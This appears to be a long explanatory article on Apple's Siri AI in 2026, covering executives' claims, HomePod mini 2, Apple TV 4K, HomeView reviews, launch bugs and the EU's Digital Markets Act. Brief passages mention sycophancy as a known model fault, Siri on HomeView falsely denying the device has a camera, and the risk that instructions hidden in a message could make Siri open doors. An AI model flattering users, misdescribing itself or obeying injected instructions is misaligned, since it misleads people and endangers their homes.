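Segall asked whether users could turn the new Siri into an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. Federighi said they could not, and contrasted Apple's aims with other companies' focus on engagement, the time and attention users give a product (MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026)). He said that if someone tries to treat Siri as a romantic partner, "Siri's 100 percent not into that". Six Colors' *Siri won’t be your AI girlfriend* (2026) found this consistent with what Apple had told the site that week.

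He also said that Apple had not designed Siri AI to be sycophantic (Moon, 2026, *Apple says Siri AI won't suck up to you*). Sycophancy is a known fault of language models. Developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so a model can learn to flatter unless its developers work to prevent it. The results that Apple published in June don't show whether it succeeded, because they record which answers its graders preferred, and graders can prefer a flattering answer.

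Apple has a commercial reason to mean what it says about engagement. It earns most of its money from devices, so it gains little when someone talks to Siri for three hours, and long conversations on its servers cost it money. A company that makes its money from chatbot subscriptions or advertising has more to gain from a user who keeps coming back. But Apple's incentive could change if it began to charge for heavier use, and iCloud+ subscribers already get higher limits on some features.

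The voice is harder to reconcile with the idea of a plain tool. Apple gave Siri AI more expressive speech, and people tend to respond socially to something that sounds human. Even Federighi, while ruling out romance, talked about Siri as if it had preferences. Arico (2026), in *Dear Apple, I Hate Your New AI Assistant*, a column on a conservative Massachusetts news site, objects that robots should not be "human-sounding". Arico is one columnist, but she was writing for general readers, and she complained that Apple had gone too far, not that Siri lags behind ChatGPT.

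### Small tasks on a familiar phone

Pogue's experience is decent evidence that an assistant for small tasks can be useful, and it closely matches what Joswiak and Federighi described. At a dinner with friends, he asked Siri AI which three old women in Greek mythology shared one eye (the Graeae), then photographed the bill and had the assistant split it. He writes that he has largely stopped opening apps and instead holds down a button, asks, gets an answer and puts the phone away.

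*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), a podcaster's log of Siri AI's hits and misses, describes a similar experience. While recording a video about an app called Blip, the podcaster vaguely remembered giving its developer money and asked Siri AI whether she had. Within a second or two it found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. She types without capitals or question marks and her requests still work, which supports Apple's idea that people should not need any special skill.

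Siri AI worked less well for her on walks, where she had long relied on Siri while listening to podcasts. She found the new version "very hit or miss". Heer also complained that it was slow to pause audio. These failures particularly hurt Apple's case. If Apple asks people to judge Siri AI by everyday tasks, it can't excuse poor podcast control by saying it never meant to compete at writing software.

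These three all write or podcast about technology, so none of them is an everyday user in Joswiak's sense. People who have never thought about how an assistant works could have an easier time because they ask for less, or a harder time because they give up after the first wrong answer.

Apple's other advantage is that Siri AI arrives in a free software update on a phone people already carry, with no new account to open. Before Apple had built it, Joswiak told the technology site EFTM that the company wanted to help people "do more with the devices they already use". But Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Many people with no interest in technology keep a phone for five years, so they won't have one of these models yet, but they can run ChatGPT on the phone they have.

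### The ordinary people who already use chatbots

Apple's pitch is weakest where it suggests that other companies' AI is for enthusiasts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The number of people using chatbots today is probably higher, since that figure is over a year old and covers only one of them. A group that large must be mostly ordinary people, and many of them presumably ask for the kind of help Apple has in mind, such as a recipe or help with an awkward email.

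The day after the June keynote, Caswell (2026) argued in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri* that Apple had finally fixed Siri, but that ChatGPT and agents had meanwhile changed what people want from AI. Barlow (2026), in *Apple just turned Siri into a true AI companion*, argued that the upgrade had less to do with what customers wanted than with where the industry was heading. Caswell thinks Apple is giving people too little, while Barlow thinks it is giving them something they never asked for. Both can be right about different iPhone owners, and "everyday people" is too broad a group to have one view of what an assistant should do.

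Joswiak's remark is more defensible if he meant only the most devoted users, who run several agents at once and compare each new model. There are few of them, and a company could sensibly decide not to design a phone's assistant around them, though they also buy Apple products. Heer joked that the fringe might be upset enough for Apple to restock refurbished Mac Studios, presumably because enthusiasts have been buying up these powerful desktop computers to run AI models at home.

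Apple's record gives some grounds for a more serious suspicion, that it praises modest AI because that is what it can make. When Joswiak spoke to EFTM, the old Siri passed harder questions to ChatGPT, and EFTM presented the chatbot as an optional extra. Siri AI answers such questions itself, and Apple now advertises that ability. So Apple's view of what ordinary people need from AI has changed along with what it could offer them.

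Apple also depends on the race that its executives criticise, because Siri AI draws on Google's Gemini models and would be a worse everyday assistant if companies were not "racing forward". iMagazine's *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), a Polish account of the profile, identifies Gemini and the things Apple does not have to do itself as two of its themes. Buying in the technology is a good strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the most advanced AI serves mainly to dazzle insiders.

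In Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*, published the day after the profile, Caswell took Ternus's side of the argument more seriously than Heer had, despite having been so doubtful in June. The article presents Apple as betting on an advantage other than intelligence. The bet is plausible for requests that depend on a person's own messages and calendar, where access matters more than ability, but much less so for general questions, which a user can ask any chatbot.

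### Sag's doubt about public awareness

Apple's pitch also depends on everyday people trying the new assistant. Anshel Sag, the Moor Insights & Strategy analyst, told Herrera on the day of the HomeView announcement that the general public seemed largely unaware that Apple had upgraded Siri. He thought Apple had to change that quickly if it wanted wider adoption. This was an analyst's impression a month after the release, and he gave Herrera no survey figures. It is still plausible, because Siri AI keeps the old name, users start it the same way, and people who learned years ago that Siri couldn't do much beyond setting a timer have little reason to try it again.

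Apple's aim of making an assistant that people barely notice may make this worse. Such an assistant is pleasant to use but hard to advertise, and someone who taps a calendar suggestion in Messages may never connect it with Siri. Chatbot makers don't have this problem because their users open an app with the product's name on it.

Herrera describes the home products as a new distribution channel for Siri AI, and Apple hopes they will get more people to try it. HomeView can only partly do this. Its personal answers require an iPhone or iPad that can run Siri AI, so it reminds those users of a feature they already have. HomeView offers more to relatives and guests whose phones are too old to run Siri AI, because they can hear it answer general questions there.

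### How far HomeView fits the pitch

Much of HomeView's design suits people who don't want to think about AI. AppleInsider reports that Apple's executives saw part of Siri AI's "magic" in how little users should have to interact with it. Many of the device's functions need no spoken request, and nothing about it encourages long conversations. A parent with wet hands can ask for a timer in whatever words come to mind.

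The requirements for personal answers don't fit Apple's pitch well. In many families, only the person who cares most about phones will have a device that qualifies. The others can ask about eclipses but not about their own dentist's appointment, which is the more everyday question. Privacy alone does not explain why the device must run Apple Intelligence, since an older iPhone can also confirm that its owner is at home. Apple may need the newer phone to do some of the processing, or it may want to give people a reason to upgrade.

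The pitch also fits poorly with Apple's claim that HomeView needed Siri AI. That claim makes sense only if ordinary households want much more from an assistant than lights, timers and other small, fixed tasks.

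## HomePod mini 2 and Apple TV 4K: which had Siri AI at release

Apple presented Siri AI as essential to HomeView but sold a new speaker, HomePod mini 2, without it. The speaker, which Apple also announced on 13 October 2026, went on sale on 30 October at $149 and still lacked Siri AI in early December. The new Apple TV 4K had Siri AI when it went on sale at $299 on 13 November, the same day as HomeView.

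### The new speaker

HomePod mini 2 looks much like the 2020 original, a fabric-covered ball 3.3 inches tall with a touch surface on top. The S10 chip, which Apple first used in the Apple Watch Series 10, replaces the older S5, and the speaker now supports Wi-Fi 6E and Bluetooth 6. According to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2*, it has the same arrangement of one full-range driver and two passive radiators as the original, but one fewer microphone. The chip analyses music as it plays and adjusts the loudness and driver movement to suit it.

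Sound Glow makes the touch surface pulse in time with the music, in colours taken from the album's artwork. The original HomePod mini gets the same feature with software version 27.2, according to the hardware reference site EveryMac, so Sound Glow is not a reason to replace one.

Four-speaker surround sound for films works only with the 2026 Apple TV 4K, which detects where each speaker is and adjusts its timing and volume. All four speakers can be HomePod mini 2s, or two can be second-generation HomePods, as long as the front two match each other and the rear two do too. A household starting from nothing would pay $895 for the Apple TV and four HomePod mini 2s.

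### The wait for Siri AI on the speaker

Apple disclosed on the first day, in the small print of its website and press release, that the HomePod mini 2 would not have Siri AI at release (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won’t have Siri AI at launch*). The main text of Apple's product page gives a different impression, saying that Siri on the speaker "puts a powerful AI assistant right at the center of your home". A short line below adds that this is "coming in a future software update".

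The HomePod mini 2's first software update after release, version 27.2.1 on 13 November, left Siri AI switched off, and Apple still gave no date for it, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai (2026), *audioOS 27.2.1*.

Siri AI reached the HomePod mini 2 in beta on 30 November. AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026) reports that the third beta of the 27.3 software let developers use it if they had a paired iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence. In *HomePod mini 2 Gains Siri AI in Latest Developer Betas*, Levytam (2026) wrote that this fulfilled Apple's promise. That was premature, because Apple had promised Siri AI to everyone who bought the speaker, not only developers. Pandey (2026), in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, expected the general release in December. On 5 December, after the first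 buyers had waited five weeks, Apple's product page still listed Siri AI as a future update.

In the meantime they had the old Siri, which can play music, control the home and, with the help of an iPhone, read out a user's calendar or messages. The original HomePod mini already did nearly all of this.

Siri AI will start on the speaker in English only, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Singapore and South Africa. Apple also sells the speaker in Ireland, where its product page describes the ordinary Siri, but it doesn't sell HomeView there. Apple evidently thinks people will buy a small music speaker with the old assistant, but not a $299 smart display with it.

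### What the speaker can do without an iPhone

According to the report that Tsai quotes, HomePod mini 2 has only 2 gigabytes of memory, and a device needs at least 8 to run Siri AI by itself. Apple's smallest on-device language model has 3 billion parameters. If each were compressed to 4 bits, as is common, the model would fill roughly 1.5 gigabytes and leave very little memory for the music, the microphones and the rest of the software.

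The speaker handles some tasks itself, including wake-word detection, Sound Recognition and home hub functions. It can also analyse video from compatible security cameras before encrypting the recordings and sending them to iCloud.

The speaker needs another device to answer personal requests such as "what time did Mom say she was coming over?", one of Apple's examples for it. It has no copy of the user's messages, so more memory alone would not let it answer. Presumably it identifies the user's voice and passes the request to that person's iPhone or iPad, which searches the messages and returns an answer for the speaker to read out. Unlike HomeView, the speaker has no camera to help identify the user when the voice match is uncertain.

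It is less clear whether general questions will work when no suitable phone is at home. MacRumors' guide to the speaker says in one place that Siri AI needs a connected device "for processing power", and in another that it needs one for personal context. The guide also says that the home's owner must have a device that supports Apple Intelligence to switch Siri AI on, after which people with older phones can ask general questions and get better music suggestions. The most natural reading is that general questions go to Apple's servers and the owner's device is needed only to activate the feature, but the guide does not say whether that device must stay in the house.

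Under the activation rule, if a father set up the home in Apple's Home app and has an iPhone 14, Siri AI won't work on the speaker even if everyone else in the family has the latest iPhone. Apple's *HomePod mini 2 Technical Specifications* list an iPhone or iPad as a requirement, so a household with only Android phones and no iPad can't use the speaker normally.

### The new Apple TV 4K and its assistant

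The 2026 Apple TV 4K is the same small black box as its 2022 predecessor, with its status light moved to the middle. Apple's specifications list an A19 chip, though early accounts disagreed about whether it was an A19 or an A19 Pro. Apple says the processor is up to 50 percent faster than the previous model's A15 and the graphics are up to twice as fast. The box also supports Wi-Fi 7 and has 128 gigabytes of storage, the same as the more expensive 2022 model and twice as much as the cheaper one.

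The important addition to the Apple TV 4K for Siri is a set of three microphones. Users can now speak to the box from across the room; previously, they held down a button on the remote. To pick out a voice while a film is playing, the box uses echo cancellation, which subtracts its own sound from the microphones' input. The remote can also play a sound when it is lost, and an iPhone can guide the user to it.

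Apple (2026) said in its press release that the Apple TV 4K "features Siri AI", and the main text gave no delay like the HomePod mini 2's. A press release is weak evidence because Apple advertised Siri features in 2024 that it did not deliver, but reviewers found the assistant on the finished product. AppleInsider's *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* (2026), published the day before the release, said the box came with a personalised AI assistant. TechRadar's *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* judged how much Siri AI added to the box's value. Levytam (2026), in *New Apple TV 4K With A19 and Siri AI Now Available*, also listed the assistant as part of the product on the day of release.

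Some accounts nevertheless said the Apple TV 4K shipped without Siri AI, probably because they confused it with the HomePod mini 2. Fortune expected Siri AI to arrive on the Apple TV 4K as a beta, which is how Apple labeled it on its other devices that autumn.

On a television, Siri AI mainly helps people choose something to watch. MacRumors' *Apple TV* gives some of Apple's sample requests. A user can ask which Apple TV shows won Emmy awards this year and then say "More award-winning comedies", which Siri must understand as a follow-up. To answer "Is this appropriate for a 15-year-old?", Siri must know which title is on the screen. For "Play the show Alinda recommended", it must find Alinda's message. The user's messages are on the phone, so this request works only with a connected iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence, even though the Apple TV's A19 chip is fast enough for an iPhone.

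### Older speakers and television boxes

People who own the 2022 Apple TV 4K may not need a new one to get Siri AI. The day after the announcement, Henderson (2026) reported in *Hold on, your existing Apple TV 4K is getting a Siri AI update too* that existing models appeared set to get the assistant. MacRumors recommends the 2022 model for that reason to people who want a cheaper box, but it wrote before the new box went on sale and gave no date for the update. Owners will still have to use the remote to talk to Siri because the older box has no microphones.

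The plan for the 2022 box also suggests that Siri AI on a television does not need the new chip. That box has an A15, from the same chip family as the iPhone 14, which cannot run Siri AI. Apple must therefore be planning to do most of the processing on its servers or on a connected phone.

Older HomePods look less likely to get Siri AI. Apple promises it for HomePod mini 2 on its product page, but MacRumors' guide does not mention the update for any other HomePod. That includes the larger 2023 model, which Apple still sells for $349. If Apple does not update that model, its most expensive speaker will have a weaker assistant than the cheaper HomePod mini 2.

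Apple may have a technical reason for leaving Siri AI off its older speakers. *Apple HomePod mini 2 review* (Steele, 2026) describes the new speaker's S10 as the chip that is supposed to power Siri AI, and the older speakers have older chips. But the new speaker has too little memory to run the assistant on its own, so the S10 probably does only a small part of the processing. Apple might be able to support the 2023 HomePod in the same way. It also has a commercial reason to save the feature for new products.

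### Prices

Apple raised the prices of both product lines twice in 2026, first for the old models in June and then with the new ones in October.

| Product | Before June 2026 | From June 2026 | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomePod mini | $99 | $129 | $149 |
| Apple TV 4K, 64 GB | $129 | $199 | No successor |
| Apple TV 4K, 128 GB | $149 | $249 | $299 |

MacRumors puts the Apple TV's price increase at $50, which is correct when measured from June. Since the spring, however, the price of the 128 GB model has doubled, and the cheapest new Apple TV costs $170 more than the cheapest one did then. The speaker costs about 50% more than it did in the spring.

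Siri AI is probably not the main cause of the price increases. Apple blamed the June increases for the Apple TV on a shortage of memory chips, according to Yanko Design's *Apple TV 4K Is Coming September 9, With a Gemini-Powered Siri*. Those increases applied to four-year-old hardware that did not yet have the assistant. The 128-gigabyte box went up by $100 in June, twice as much as it did with the new model.

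Rival boxes have usually cost much less. In 2024, Google launched its TV Streamer and Roku launched a new version of the Ultra, its top streaming box, both at $99.99. The memory shortage may have made both more expensive since. Even so, Apple has dropped the cheaper version and has nothing new for people who only want to watch Netflix on an older television.

### Reviews

Reviewers disagreed mainly about whether to judge the HomePod mini 2 by its sound or by its lack of Siri AI. Hardy (2026), in *HomePod mini 2 offers a big step up from the original*, praised its richer bass and faster performance and considered it a worthwhile upgrade. Steele, in Engadget, called it "necessary, but underwhelming". Jewiss (2026), in *HomePod Mini 2 Review*, thought it was a great speaker but not much of an upgrade until Siri AI arrives.

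An improvement in sound is plausible but hard to confirm. MacRumors (2026) noted that Apple's press release praised the speaker's audio without explicitly calling it better than the original's, although a few early reviewers heard a difference. Because the driver and radiators are arranged as before, much of any improvement probably comes from the new chip's processing.

All three reviewers tested the speaker before Apple had released Siri AI for it, so they could not judge how quickly it answers. Speed will matter because the speaker has to send personal requests to a phone and wait for the reply.

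The Apple TV 4K received warmer reviews, though some criticized its price. What Hi-Fi?'s *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* called it the best video streamer available but found the price rise disappointing and the improvements in picture and sound subtle. AppleInsider called the price "eye-watering". *Apple TV 4K (2026) Review* (Jewiss, 2026) ranked it first among dedicated streaming devices but found it harder to recommend to people who already own an Apple TV.

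Hardy (2026), in *Why new Apple TV 4K is worth its hefty price*, was the exception, counting the smarter Siri among the reasons to pay. TechRadar's reviewer, a long-time Apple TV fan, concluded that Siri AI was "very, very far from justifying this new high price". TechRadar's view is more convincing for owners of the 2022 box, because an update should give them the assistant without a new purchase.

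## HomeView on sale: reviews and early use

HomeView had Siri AI from its first day on sale, so reviewers and buyers could judge the combination Apple had long delayed. Most reviewers liked the hardware but were much less happy with the software, and Siri AI drew the most complaints.

### Deliveries and waiting times

Apple released the HomeView on schedule. AppleInsider's *First HomeView and Apple TV 4K pre-orders start arriving* (2026) reports that customers around the world began receiving HomeViews on 13 November, and that Apple's shops had them too. *HomeView 27.2.2* (Caruana, 2026) gives the price as A$449 including tax in Australia, one of the seven launch countries.

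Buyers who did not order quickly faced a long wait. On 16 October, three days after orders opened, MacRumors' *Didn't Pre-Order Apple's HomeView?* (2026) put US delivery of some colours in early December. A month later, Hardy's *Apple HomeView wait times stretch out into January* (2026) also found the device scarce in shops. By 1 December, the wait in Apple's US online store was eight to ten weeks, according to TecStudio's *Apple HomeView enfrenta espera de até 10 semanas para entrega nos EUA* (2026), which cites a check by 9to5Mac. A HomeView ordered that day was expected to arrive between 26 January and 9 February.

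These waits applied to the table version. Apple could still deliver the wall version the same week, according to iTouch.hu's *Az Apple HomeView kiszállítás februárra csúszik* (2026). The two versions share a screen and presumably most of their electronics, so a shortage of those parts probably isn't the cause. Either Apple cannot make the speaker base fast enough, or it misjudged how many people would want each version.

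iTouch.hu concludes that Apple badly underestimated demand. That may be right, but waiting times are no substitute for a sales figure, because they depend on how many units Apple built as well as on how many people ordered one. A small production run could cause the same ten-week wait as a very popular product. Apple's financial results are unlikely to settle the matter, because they don't list home products separately.

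### Who tested it, and where

Most of the main reviews appeared on 12 November, the day before the release, and several reviewers had used the device for about a week. Snell (2026), in *HomeView review*, kept the table version on the bar in his kitchen, where he had used Google and Amazon displays for years. Horaczek (2026), in *Apple HomeView smart home hub review*, also tested one in a kitchen. Jacob Krol, in TechRadar's *I spent 8 days with an Apple HomeView in my kitchen*, also used a second unit on a wall. Mike Prospero, in Tom's Guide's *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week*, ran HomeView alongside an Amazon smart display.

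Joanna Stern, a technology journalist with a young son, probably gave HomeView its most demanding test. She had spent years fitting her house with products that Siri could control, including a lock, a garage door opener and motorised shades. Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026) quotes much of her video about the test.

Steele (2026), in *Apple HomeView review*, gave HomeView the highest of the four scores that Voorhees collected in *Apple HomeView Review Roundup* (2026).

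| Review | Score | Main praise | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget (Steele) | 8.4 out of 10 | Design, screen and sound | Depends on an iPhone or iPad; poor for watching video |
| TechRadar (Krol) | 4 out of 5 | Sound, clock faces and FaceTime | Few apps from other companies; some slow answers |
| The Verge (Jennifer Pattison Tuohy) | 7 out of 10 | Runs a complex home but is simple to use | Clumsy authentication; private messages left on screen |
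| Tom's Guide (Prospero) | 2.5 out of 5 | Hardware, music and links with the iPhone | Siri weaker than Alexa+; few streaming apps |

Different expectations explain much of the gap between Krol's and Prospero's reviews. Both liked the hardware and sound but found few apps. Krol was glad that HomeView wasn't another entertainment screen, while Prospero was disappointed that it wasn't a small television. Prospero's score is therefore more relevant to readers who want to watch Netflix while cooking.

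Reviewers who gave no score also disagreed about who HomeView suits. Chance Miller of 9to5Mac came to rely on it every day for timers, recipes and music. Snell decided to keep it and put his Google display in the recycling pile. The video reviewer Brian Tong, who already had devices from Google and Amazon, found it hard to justify another. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView review* (2026) described HomeView as having potential but did not yet recommend it for everyone, and MobileSyrup's *Apple HomeView looks like a smart hub, but fills a different niche* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

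### Siri AI's answers and speed

Stern called Siri on HomeView "about as reliable as a Magic 8 Ball". In one unusually slow case, it took three minutes to reply when her son asked what 10 times 40 was. MacTechNews' *HomeView* describes owners who also waited several minutes for an answer.

Snell had milder trouble with Siri AI, which sometimes failed to respond or answered inaccurately, but at other times worked just as Apple advertised. Krol found it useful and much smarter than before, although some requests took longer than he wanted.

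Snell also calls HomeView "fast and responsive", but he was comparing it with Google and Amazon displays that he had found slow. His praise may not contradict the complaints about speed, since a touchscreen can react immediately even when the assistant does not. Anyone who mostly taps the screen will probably find HomeView quick.

People who compared it with an older HomePod were less impressed. Tsai (2026), in *HomeView Reviews*, collected early reactions from writers and developers. Mario Guzmán found Siri AI on HomeView noticeably slower than the old Siri on his HomePod, which frustrated him when setting several timers while cooking. Dan Moren, who writes for Six Colors with Snell, wanted HomeView to get faster and more reliable at everything his HomePod mini already did before he trusted it with anything else. Heer made a similar complaint about Siri AI on the phone, so HomeView's hardware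 is probably not the only cause.

### Several Siris in one house

Some of the trouble came from having other Apple devices nearby. When someone calls Siri, several devices may pick up the request, but only one should answer. In Stern's home, another device often responded to requests she meant for HomeView. Once, HomeView announced that it was downloading support for Siri, and her iPhone responded as if she had asked for help installing the Apple Support app.

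The developer Christian Selig found that HomeView took over requests from his other speakers but didn't act on them. It recovered on its own a few hours later. Even when Guzmán stood next to his HomePod, HomeView still answered.

These are only a few accounts, but they suggest one reason experiences differed so much. A reviewer with one HomeView in a quiet kitchen may never see the problem, while someone with a HomePod in every room could run into it every day. Unfortunately for Apple, people who own many of its devices are also the most likely to buy a HomeView.

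### The garage door

The best-known failure Stern reported was partly a deliberate choice by Apple. When she asked HomeView to open her garage, Siri told her to use the Home app, which was on the same screen. Apple said it had blocked spoken requests to open doors because a stranger could shout one from outside. Users could still open doors by tapping the screen.

Stern objected that HomeView could see her face and relied on it to show her private information. Siri replied that the device had no camera. A HomePod has no camera, so Apple may have reused instructions it wrote for its speakers, but a language model can also make up such a claim.

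Apple promised to fix both problems in a December software update. HomeView would open doors by voice once it had recognised the user, and Siri would stop denying that it had a camera. *HomeView Reviews Are In, and Apple Promises a December Siri Fix* (Qureshi, 2026) describes the update as a general remedy for Siri's faults, but the promise that Slashdot reports does not cover slow answers or confusion between devices.

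The update had not arrived by 5 December. It will make HomeView more convenient but somewhat riskier. As long as Siri can't open doors from HomeView, an attacker presumably can't make it do so by hiding instructions in a message. Once Apple lifts the restriction, the front door's security will depend more on other safeguards.

### Recognition and messages left on the screen

Stern concluded that face recognition worked well, but Pattison Tuohy sometimes found it clumsy to prove who she was. They may not disagree, because her trouble could have come from the second check, which depends on the person's phone or tablet.

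Pattison Tuohy discovered a more serious weakness. After someone opened personal content and walked away, it could stay on the screen for the next person to see. She could read her daughter's text messages, according to a Mac Observer article that Tsai quotes. Apparently HomeView had been too slow to return to the household screen, and had not mistaken her for her daughter.

Apple's elaborate protection for camera data doesn't stop other people from reading messages left on the screen. A shorter delay before the screen changes back would help but would annoy a cook who steps away from a recipe, so Apple would do better to hide messages quickly and leave recipes open. Until then, families can reduce the risk by closing Messages before they leave the room. Prospero also wished HomeView had a physical switch for the camera and microphones, which would have let a family turn them off without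 relying on software.

### Lights and other companies' products

HomeView's strengths included controlling smart home devices that already worked with Apple's Home app. Stern was satisfied with the smart home control, apart from the doors. Her house included Ring and Nest devices that don't normally work with Siri, but she had connected them through a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which translated between the systems. Most families won't set up anything like that. Horaczek advises people whose cameras, locks or sensors don't work with Apple Home to plan replacements before they buy a HomeView.

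The on-screen controls were less flexible than Snell expected. From the Home Modular face, he could turn on a dimmable light only at full brightness. To dim it, he had to open the Home app, find the light and swipe. HomeView can show widgets from an iPhone, but only the small square ones. When he deleted a clock from one face, he could not add it back.

Snell traced this awkwardness to the software's mixed origins. Its faces resemble those of an Apple Watch, and some apps seem to come from the iPad and others from the Apple TV. Other companies' audio apps, such as Spotify, run on the iPhone and appear on HomeView through CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards. Gruber was harsher and thought the software lacked "cohesion and vision and polish". After a week, his family was still wondering what to do with the device.

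### Sound, calls and video

Steele, Krol, Prospero and Stern all praised the sound, even though Prospero gave HomeView the lowest of the four scores. Krol was praising the table version, the only one with a woofer. Their agreement is fairly convincing because they differ so much otherwise, though it is not a measurement.

Krol also counted FaceTime calls among HomeView's strengths. Streaming video was its weak point. Steele did not think HomeView was a good way to watch it, and Prospero and Tong wanted more to watch.

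### Households without a recent iPhone

Setting up HomeView requires an iPhone or iPad running iOS or iPadOS 27.2 or later. TechRadar lists this as a drawback, along with the need for a newer iPhone or iPad to use all of HomeView's features. Owners on Reddit also complained that HomeView depends on an iPhone, according to iMore's *Apple HomeView’s first few days* (2026).

The reviews are a weak guide for people with older phones. Technology reviewers usually own recent iPhones, so most of their praise for personalised screens and answers is for features that people with older phones would not get. Their findings about the speakers, touchscreen and light controls should still apply.

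### Complaints from the first owners

Within three days of the release, a complaint thread on the MacRumors forum had more than a hundred posts. Several owners could not set timers or alarms by voice. Siri told them that HomeView needed a software update, even though the device showed that it was up to date. Others asked for music and got nothing, or heard it start on their iPhone instead. The writer Kirk McElhearn turned Siri AI off because it so often failed at timers, alarms and his grocery list.

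One owner reported that a senior adviser at AppleCare, Apple's support service, had heard of the timer fault from other customers and suggested restarting the paired iPhone, which had cleared it. If this is right, the fault was at least partly in the connection between the two devices, and a timer could fail because of the phone.

The complaints soon spread beyond one forum. In *HomeView problems*, Sellers (2026) cites Macworld's description of a product "deluged with complaints" and reports having problems too. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Apple's buggy HomeView launch is making Google Home look good* that some buyers returned their HomeViews. But the Reddit owners in iMore's account also praised HomeView's uses in the kitchen, and Caruana found several owners whose units worked as they expected.

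These accounts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people with a broken timer are much more likely to post than people with a working one, and a hundred posts can come from far fewer than a hundred owners. Still, several people described the same odd error message, which points to a software fault rather than setup mistakes.

### Two updates in three weeks

Apple acknowledged some faults five days after the release, when it issued version 27.2.1. Caruana gives the three that Apple named:

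- Setting up a shared album on the Photos face could stop HomeView from downloading the files that Siri needs.
- Siri requests could fail if the paired iPhone or iPad was running a test version of the 27.3 software.
- Connecting another home hub could remove HomeView from the home.

The first fault could explain why some owners, and perhaps Stern, kept hearing that HomeView was downloading Siri. The second would mostly affect people who install test software, who are probably common among first-day buyers and forum members, so early complaints may overstate how often ordinary households will have trouble.

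Apple did not mention timers, alarms or music in its list. Its notes for version 27.2.2, which followed in early December, include only unspecified bug fixes, so owners have to try a timer to find out whether it now works.

Caruana considers this a rough start and contrasts it with the Vision Pro headset, which received one update in its first ten days on sale in 2024. But HomeView also received only one update in its first ten days, so the failure of such basic functions is better evidence of a rough start than the number of updates.

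Reviewers probably tested slightly different software from what buyers received. Apple dated version 27.2 to 12 November, the day the reviews came out, so the reviewers must have spent most of their week on an earlier build. This difference can't explain Siri's faults, since owners with the finished version reported similar ones. In *Apple HomeView Review*, published after the first update, Jewiss (2026) still found flaws on 1 December but judged HomeView's overall convenience worth the price.

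### The teardown

Hardware faults may be harder to fix. iFixit, which sells repair parts and publishes repair guides, took a HomeView apart in the week of the release. *HomeView Teardown* (Frauenheim, 2026) calls the device "a surprising step backward" because Apple had lately been making its iPads and HomePods easier to repair. iFixit damaged internal components while opening the device, according to a MacRumors report that Tsai quotes.

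People usually open an iPad to replace a worn battery, but HomeView works only while plugged in, so it presumably has no battery. It is more likely to need repair for a cracked screen, because it stands on a kitchen counter and people turn and tilt it by hand. If experienced technicians can't open it without damaging it, an owner has little chance of replacing the screen at home, and an independent repair shop may not want to try.

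## Why HomeView is not sold in the European Union

Apple does not sell HomeView in any of the European Union's 27 member states. In its notice, Apple says this is because Siri AI is "currently unavailable in iOS in the EU". On the day of the announcement, MacRumors' *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* (2026) reported that Apple had given no EU release date. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) noted that Apple's disputes with European regulators had not affected its hardware before.

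Thesis9's *Why Can't You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026) explains that the United Kingdom left the EU before the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the competition law at the centre of the dispute, took effect. A household in Belfast can therefore buy a HomeView, but one in Dublin cannot.

In June, Apple withheld Siri AI from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In October, it withheld HomeView because European iPhones lack Siri AI. The DMA is directly relevant to the Siri AI decision but less so to the HomeView decision.

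### Where Siri AI works in the EU

Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset. Apple's Irish website describes it as "not initially available" only on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS, the systems on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. The word "initially" suggests Apple expects to release it on those devices eventually.

European privacy law evidently doesn't prevent Apple from offering an assistant that uses personal data, since Apple's Irish site advertises that Siri AI on the Mac can find an email buried in a user's inbox. The DMA does not impose the same obligations on macOS and visionOS as on the iPhone's software, according to 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026).

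mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's legal argument a pretext and suspects that Siri AI simply isn't finished, since it still lacks many languages, including German. Missing languages would be a good reason to delay a release in Germany. They don't explain why an English speaker in Ireland can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone.

Language may matter more for HomeView, because Siri AI works only in English on it. All seven launch countries have large English-speaking populations, and Apple isn't selling HomeView in Japan or Switzerland either, which are outside the EU. Without the dispute, Apple might have started with Ireland and launched later in France and Germany. If so, the dispute has prevented far fewer HomeView sales so far than the size of the EU suggests.

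### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The DMA applies to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "gatekeepers" for particular services that many businesses depend on to reach customers. Apple's designated services are the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The list does not include macOS, watchOS or HomeView's software.

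Article 6(7) of the law, the provision at issue here, requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own products use. This is called interoperability. For example, the Commission wants people to be able to reply to iPhone notifications from another company's smartwatch.

The duty has limits. A gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its system, if it can justify them. In its answer on Siri AI, the Commission also requires the user's consent for rivals' access.

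A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeated infringements. The Commission can also issue a "specification decision", which lists measures a gatekeeper must take without accusing it of breaking the law or fining it. The Commission opened two specification proceedings on Apple's systems in September 2024, and one led to requirements for nine iOS features that connected devices use.

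### How the duty could reach Siri AI

The Commission holds that the existing duties also cover AI built into a designated platform. For example, someone in Madrid might ask an assistant on an iPhone to find the address a friend texted and put it in the calendar. Siri AI would search an index of the person's messages, then use an action that the Calendar app provides. iOS includes both the index and the system for calling app actions.

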